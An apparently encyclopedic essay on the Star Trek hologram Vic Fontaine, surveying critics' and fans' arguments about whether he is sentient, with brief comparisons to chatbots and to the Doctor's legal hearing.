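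In a 2009 list for the website io9, Charlie Jane Anders included the episode among *Star Trek*'s worst holodeck adventures and called Vic a "less cool Guinan", after the wise bartender who listens to everyone's troubles in *The Next Generation*. The comparison fits both the adviser Behr first imagined and this episode, in which Vic does surprisingly little in his own rescue, as Ex Astris Scientia also notes. But Anders liked "It's Only a Paper Moon", where Vic has something to lose and does more than listen.

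### Vic's other appearances

In Vic's smaller appearances, the crew mostly treat him as a friend. Bashir and Quark bring him their disappointment over Jadzia Dax in "Tears of the Prophets", and Nog's father, Rom, auditions for him as a singer. Worf, as usual, is the exception. In "Image in the Sand", grieving for Jadzia, he makes Vic sing her favorite song and then wrecks the lounge. Ex Astris Scientia observes that Vic's complaints about the damage sound silly, since someone could repair it at the push of a button, but make sense if the lounge is his home, and that Worf treats him like any other hologram. In "The Emperor's New Cloak", the apparently human Vic of the parallel universe dies in a gunfight soon after he appears. Nobody explains how a computer program came to have a human double, and the scene is a joke that gives no evidence of what the hologram can feel. In the series finale,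 "What You Leave Behind", Quark plays Go Fish with Vic during the last battle of the war, and the crew hold their victory party in his lounge.

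## How critics and fans argue about Vic's sentience

Only Worf insists on the station that Vic doesn't exist, but a few people who write about the series nearly agree with him. Most of the argument takes place in reviews of "It's Only a Paper Moon" and in the comments below them. Only people who care about the episode write these comments, so they are a poor guide to what viewers in general believe, but some of the arguments are good.

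### Only a program

DeCandido is the most skeptical. He thinks Vic defers to Nog because Nog started the program. He grants that Vic is self-aware and seems real, but says Vic "can only do what he's programmed to do." On this reading, Vic resists Dax because Nog is his customer, not because he thinks staying is good for Nog.

This fits the first half of the episode fairly well. Vic is puzzled that anyone would pick a holosuite to recover in, but goes along with it. When Dax tries to pull rank, he cites the Starfleet regulation that lets Nog choose where to spend his leave. (TrekToday's review calls it "particularly pathetic" of her to tell a hologram that she outranks him.) It fits "His Way" badly, because Vic kept matchmaking in that episode after his customer walked out.

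DeCandido's general claim is also hard to test. If Felix wrote a program that can change its mind, changing its mind is something he programmed it to do. Anything Vic does will count afterward as something his program allowed, which leaves open whether he feels anything while doing it.

Vic himself agrees with DeCandido, at least when he is trying to get Nog to leave. In Hemenover's synopsis he says, "I'm not a person," and later that he is "hollow as a snare drum" compared to Nog. Nog tells Vic he doesn't seem hollow. Vic can't know what it is like to be Nog, so he has no basis for the comparison.

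DeCandido later seemed to take a quite different view in his 2021 review of the *Voyager* episode "Author, Author". He wrote that most holograms aren't sentient, but he named Moriarty, the Doctor and Vic as ones who are and who need some kind of legal standing. Perhaps he had changed his view, or perhaps he never meant to deny that Vic has a mind. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting on the earlier review, took him to mean only that Vic has "the psychology of a computer program."

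### A mind with built-in drives

Bennett himself thinks a program made to serve and entertain people would have "instincts" that shape its choices, even if it is self-aware. He compares these to the Doctor's drive to heal the sick. On this view, Vic could be sentient and still want to give guests whatever they ask for, much more than most people would. This explains why he indulged Nog, and it doesn't require him to be mindless, since humans didn't choose their appetites either. The theory explains less about what happens when Vic's drives conflict, as they do when he has to choose between his new life and Nog's recovery.

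Some fans object that somebody else chose Vic's drives. In *Do Photonics Count as Non-corporeal Entities?*, a TrekBBS thread that Shon T'Hara started about the 2026 series *Starfleet Academy*, one poster writes that Vic's aliveness is "straight out of the box factory settings" and concludes, "That's fake, or it's slavery." Felix delivered Vic more or less finished, whereas the Doctor grew into his personality over years. A commenter on Jammer's Reviews' *It's Only a Paper Moon* calls Vic "clearly sentient" and says the holosuite effectively forces him to act as a slave for something trivial.

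"Fake" seems like a mistake, because how fast a mind formed has no obvious bearing on whether it can feel. The charge of slavery is more serious. Vic can refuse to appear, which a slave usually can't do, and he enjoys his work. But Felix may have programmed that enjoyment too. Another post in the TrekBBS thread mentions *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that breeds simple people to do its menial work and be grateful for it. If Vic is sentient, his cheerfulness doesn't show that anyone treated him fairly.

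The poster who wrote about factory settings also thinks that resetting Vic every time he had a philosophical crisis would be murder, unless the crisis was only a story written to entertain the customer. "Murder" may be too strong a word, since some version of Vic would survive. Giant Freakin Robot assumes that Felix made Vic sentient on purpose, but it is clear only that Felix intended Vic to know he was a hologram, which is a smaller achievement than sentience.

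### Motives of his own

Other viewers think Vic wants things for himself. McKay B, replying to DeCandido, believes Vic had "something of a 'master plan'" to give Nog an undemanding place to recover, with the ulterior motive of continuing to exist. The evidence is the title song, which McKay B reads as a defense of moderate escapism when a self-aware hologram sings it. This is a nice reading, but Moore chose the song to comment on Nog's situation, so it is better evidence of Moore's views than of Vic's plans.

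Kristen, a commenter at Jammer's Reviews, makes a simpler case. She thinks Vic needs Nog as much as Nog needs him, and that he doesn't push Nog to leave because he will miss having a friend and being a person. This fits the episode better than a master plan does, because it explains why Vic stalls and why he is so overwhelmed when Nog arranges for him to stay on.

Another viewer there, Elliott, wishes that Vic had learned from Nog what it means to be a real person. He complains that Vic gets all his wisdom from a programmer, and finds it unsettling that a hologram has ambition and passion. Someone replies that Vic did learn something. The reply seems right, because Vic tells Nog he had no idea how much it means "to just live".

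Rex Bachmann raises a different objection in *HTF REVIEW*, a Home Theater Forum discussion of the seventh-season DVDs. He argues that the writers used Vic, like the Doctor, to "water down the concept of 'holographic entity'" and so lost whatever might make holographic life unique. He has a point, since the life Vic treasures consists of a bed, a job, a newspaper and a card game. If he has a mind, it is that of a middle-aged man from 1962, and nobody in the series asks what a hologram might want that a human wouldn't.

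### Ezri's last talk with Vic

Much of this disagreement is about one conversation. In Hemenover's account, Vic boasts that Nog has run up some stairs and says the two of them are going to Tahoe to meet "Sammy". Dax says she understands that Sammy is going to persuade Nog to leave the holosuite. Vic looks startled and says, "Well, no." She tells him to forget it, saying that she should know better than to ask for his secrets and that the casino is of course only a ploy. He agrees with a forced laugh. She mentions how glad Nog's father and stepmother will be to have him back, says she will leave the timing to Vic, and goes.

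DeCandido thinks Dax "rather stupidly" mistakes Nog's progress for a master plan of Vic's, and her incompetence is one of his two reasons for taking a point off the episode. Most readers who commented on the scene disagreed, and such comments continued for years. MisterKerr argues that Dax knows exactly why Vic hasn't acted, and is being indirect because the direct approach failed last time. Others cite her tone of voice and how heavily she stresses the idea of a plan. One reader doubted that a counselor who had done so badly could become subtle so quickly, and another replied that the scene isn't subtle at all. A more recent commenter thinks she was "kind of serious and also manipulative."

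The majority are probably right about Dax. Her earlier visit failed because she tried to give Vic orders. This time she praises him for a kindness he hasn't done and lets him notice that he hasn't done it. Jammer's Reviews also credits her with a clever technique.

The implications for Vic are less clear. If Dax is steering him, she must think he has a conscience, or at least some vanity, since her trick works by embarrassing him. But rewording a request can also change what a program does, so her success doesn't prove that he was embarrassed. If DeCandido is right and she simply blunders, Vic's change of heart is harder to reconcile with DeCandido's other claim, that Vic defers to Nog, because Nog wants to stay and Dax hasn't asked for anything. And if Vic had a plan all along, as McKay B suggests, it is odd that he says "Well, no."

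Whatever Dax intends, Vic pretends to have a plan and then goes upstairs and carries it out. A program that only deferred to its customer would have no reason to care what Dax thought of it. Felix might have written a charmer who agrees with any flattering remark, but that would explain only the forced laugh, since Vic could have agreed with her and then taken Nog to Tahoe anyway. The scene is decent evidence that Vic can see he has fallen short as a friend, though it doesn't show that he feels bad about it.

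One commenter at Jammer's Reviews thinks the script is vague on purpose, because Vic has to be alive enough for Nog to have a real friendship with him, but not so alive that staying with him would count as a full life. The commenter says O'Brien's joke about philosophy lets the writers make Vic "the exact amount of real the episode needs", and feels a little cheated by it. The site's reviewer is happy with the mystery and doubts that definite answers would improve the episode.

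### Awareness while off, and the others in the program

O'Brien assures Nog that when Vic turns himself off, he's off. But after O'Brien leaves, Vic reappears and asks Nog to stop tinkering, "now that the Chief's told you I'm smarter than the average bear", as Hemenover records it. So he knows what O'Brien said while he was supposedly off. Bennett, in the comments on DeCandido's review, thinks that a hologram who can turn himself on must have some awareness while inactive. Something in the holosuite must at least have been monitoring the conversation and determining when to bring Vic back. That needn't involve experience, just as a thermostat can turn on the heating at the right moment without experiencing anything.

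But a reader called waka couldn't see why a singer who is off most of the day would need to sleep or keep accounts. Bennett replied that the computer could work out the missing hours in milliseconds and bring Vic up to date when he came back on, so that he would remember nights he had never lived through. Vic apparently has no such memories, though, because he tells Nog that sleeping in a bed every night is new to him. One commenter at Jammer's Reviews thinks that Vic doesn't dream, and that he says good night instead of answering because the truth would have spoiled the illusion for both of them.

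Hardly anyone asks whether Vic is the only character in his program with a mind, though the trip to Tahoe raises the question. In MetaFilter's discussion, Navelgazer points out that the program apparently contains a fully realized Sammy Davis Jr., the Rat Pack singer, who performs in another city that guests can visit, and adds, "The implications of that are... something." Sammy never appears, so nobody can say what he is like. But Dax talks as if Sammy could counsel a traumatized officer, which is the skill that makes people think Vic has a mind.

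Nothing suggests that Sammy, the men Vic plays cards with, or Frankie Eyes know they are holograms, but they might still be able to feel. Anyone who thinks Vic is sentient because he behaves as if he were has at least some reason to worry about Frankie, whom the crew cheerfully hand over to the mob.

Some fans now compare holograms with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One poster in the TrekBBS thread says self-aware holograms such as Moriarty and Vic are evidently easy to create, and calls it an interesting question whether they are sentient. The poster also says that language models can pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, and asks what makes a human sentient but not a hologram. A blog post, *Computer, Delete Program* (2023), describes telling a chatbot's fictional character that it and its world were unreal.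 The character reacted with fear and curiosity, which shook the blogger. The blogger later decided that the model had only written what made sense in such a story, and suspects that a holodeck works in much the same way. The post discusses Moriarty, not Vic, but the same explanation would cover Vic's calm about being a hologram, since a lounge singer would be expected to joke about it.

### The Doctor's hearing, and being liked

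According to Redshirts Always Die's *The Moral Case Against The Holodeck*, the crews treat the Doctor and Vic as living beings because they have grown fond of them. *Voyager*'s crew began to behave differently as they got to know the Doctor, without ever deciding that he was alive. The article contrasts how Picard talks to Moriarty with how he defends his android officer Data in "The Measure of a Man", an episode about Data's legal status. It suggests that the treatment depends on how well the crew knows the being. Like Behr, a poster in another TrekBBS thread, *Vic Fontaine*, compares the crew's attachment to an audience's feelings about television characters.

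This is probably a fair account of how the crew behave, but it can't be what makes Vic sentient, because whether someone can suffer doesn't depend on being popular. Relationships might still help a mind develop. Peggy Vermeesch, a Jungian counselor, argues in a June 2026 essay that personhood in *Star Trek* emerges through relationships over time. Her main example is the Doctor, who grows after Kes starts treating his thoughts and feelings as genuine. She doesn't discuss Vic, but "It's Only a Paper Moon" would suit her argument, since Vic wouldn't have found out that he values his life if Nog hadn't moved in.

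In "Author, Author" (2001), the Doctor eventually has to make his case to people who don't know him. A publisher releases the first draft of his holographic novel against his wishes and claims that a hologram has no rights. DeCandido's review describes the hearing, where Tuvok, the ship's security chief, argues for the Doctor. Crewmates testify to his individuality, mentioning that he has taught a colleague social skills and once disobeyed the captain to help other holograms. The arbitrator won't concede that the Doctor is sentient, but rules that he counts as an artist because he created an original work. The Doctor calls the outcome "a hollow victory", although the arbitrator orders the publisher to recall every copy.

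No one ever holds a hearing about Vic, and he would struggle to win one on the Doctor's grounds because he sings other people's songs. Nog, Odo and Kira would be good character witnesses, and Vic, like the Doctor, has defied an officer. But the Doctor's friends gave the same kind of testimony and still couldn't get a ruling that he was sentient. Vic is in some ways better off without a hearing, since nearly everyone he meets already treats him as a friend, but he has no legal protection if they leave.

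### What happens to Vic afterward

Several of the crew leave the station. Redshirts Always Die raises the possibility that Quark or Kira would have turned Vic off after Sisko left, on the premise that Sisko had ordered the program to stay on. But it was Nog who arranged with Quark to keep Vic running, so Sisko's departure need not change anything.

Another worry comes from the later series *Star Trek: Picard*, in which the Federation bans synthetic life after an attack on Mars in 2385. Giant Freakin Robot asked in 2023 whether the ban had meant the end of Vic and the Doctor, and was "about 85 percent sure" that Vic was safe. The station belongs to Bajor, which hadn't joined the Federation when *Deep Space Nine* ended, so the ban may not have applied there. The remaining doubt rests partly on the mistaken idea that the program's creator was Bashir, a Starfleet officer, and not Felix. It is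 also uncertain whether the ban covered holograms, and DeCandido complains that *Picard* treats them as completely different from androids.

The ban ends after 14 years. In *Starfleet Academy*, set some 800 years after Vic's time, the Federation recognizes holograms as sentient and gives them the same rights as biological beings, as Vermeesch describes. The Doctor is still running and looks after a young hologram at the academy.
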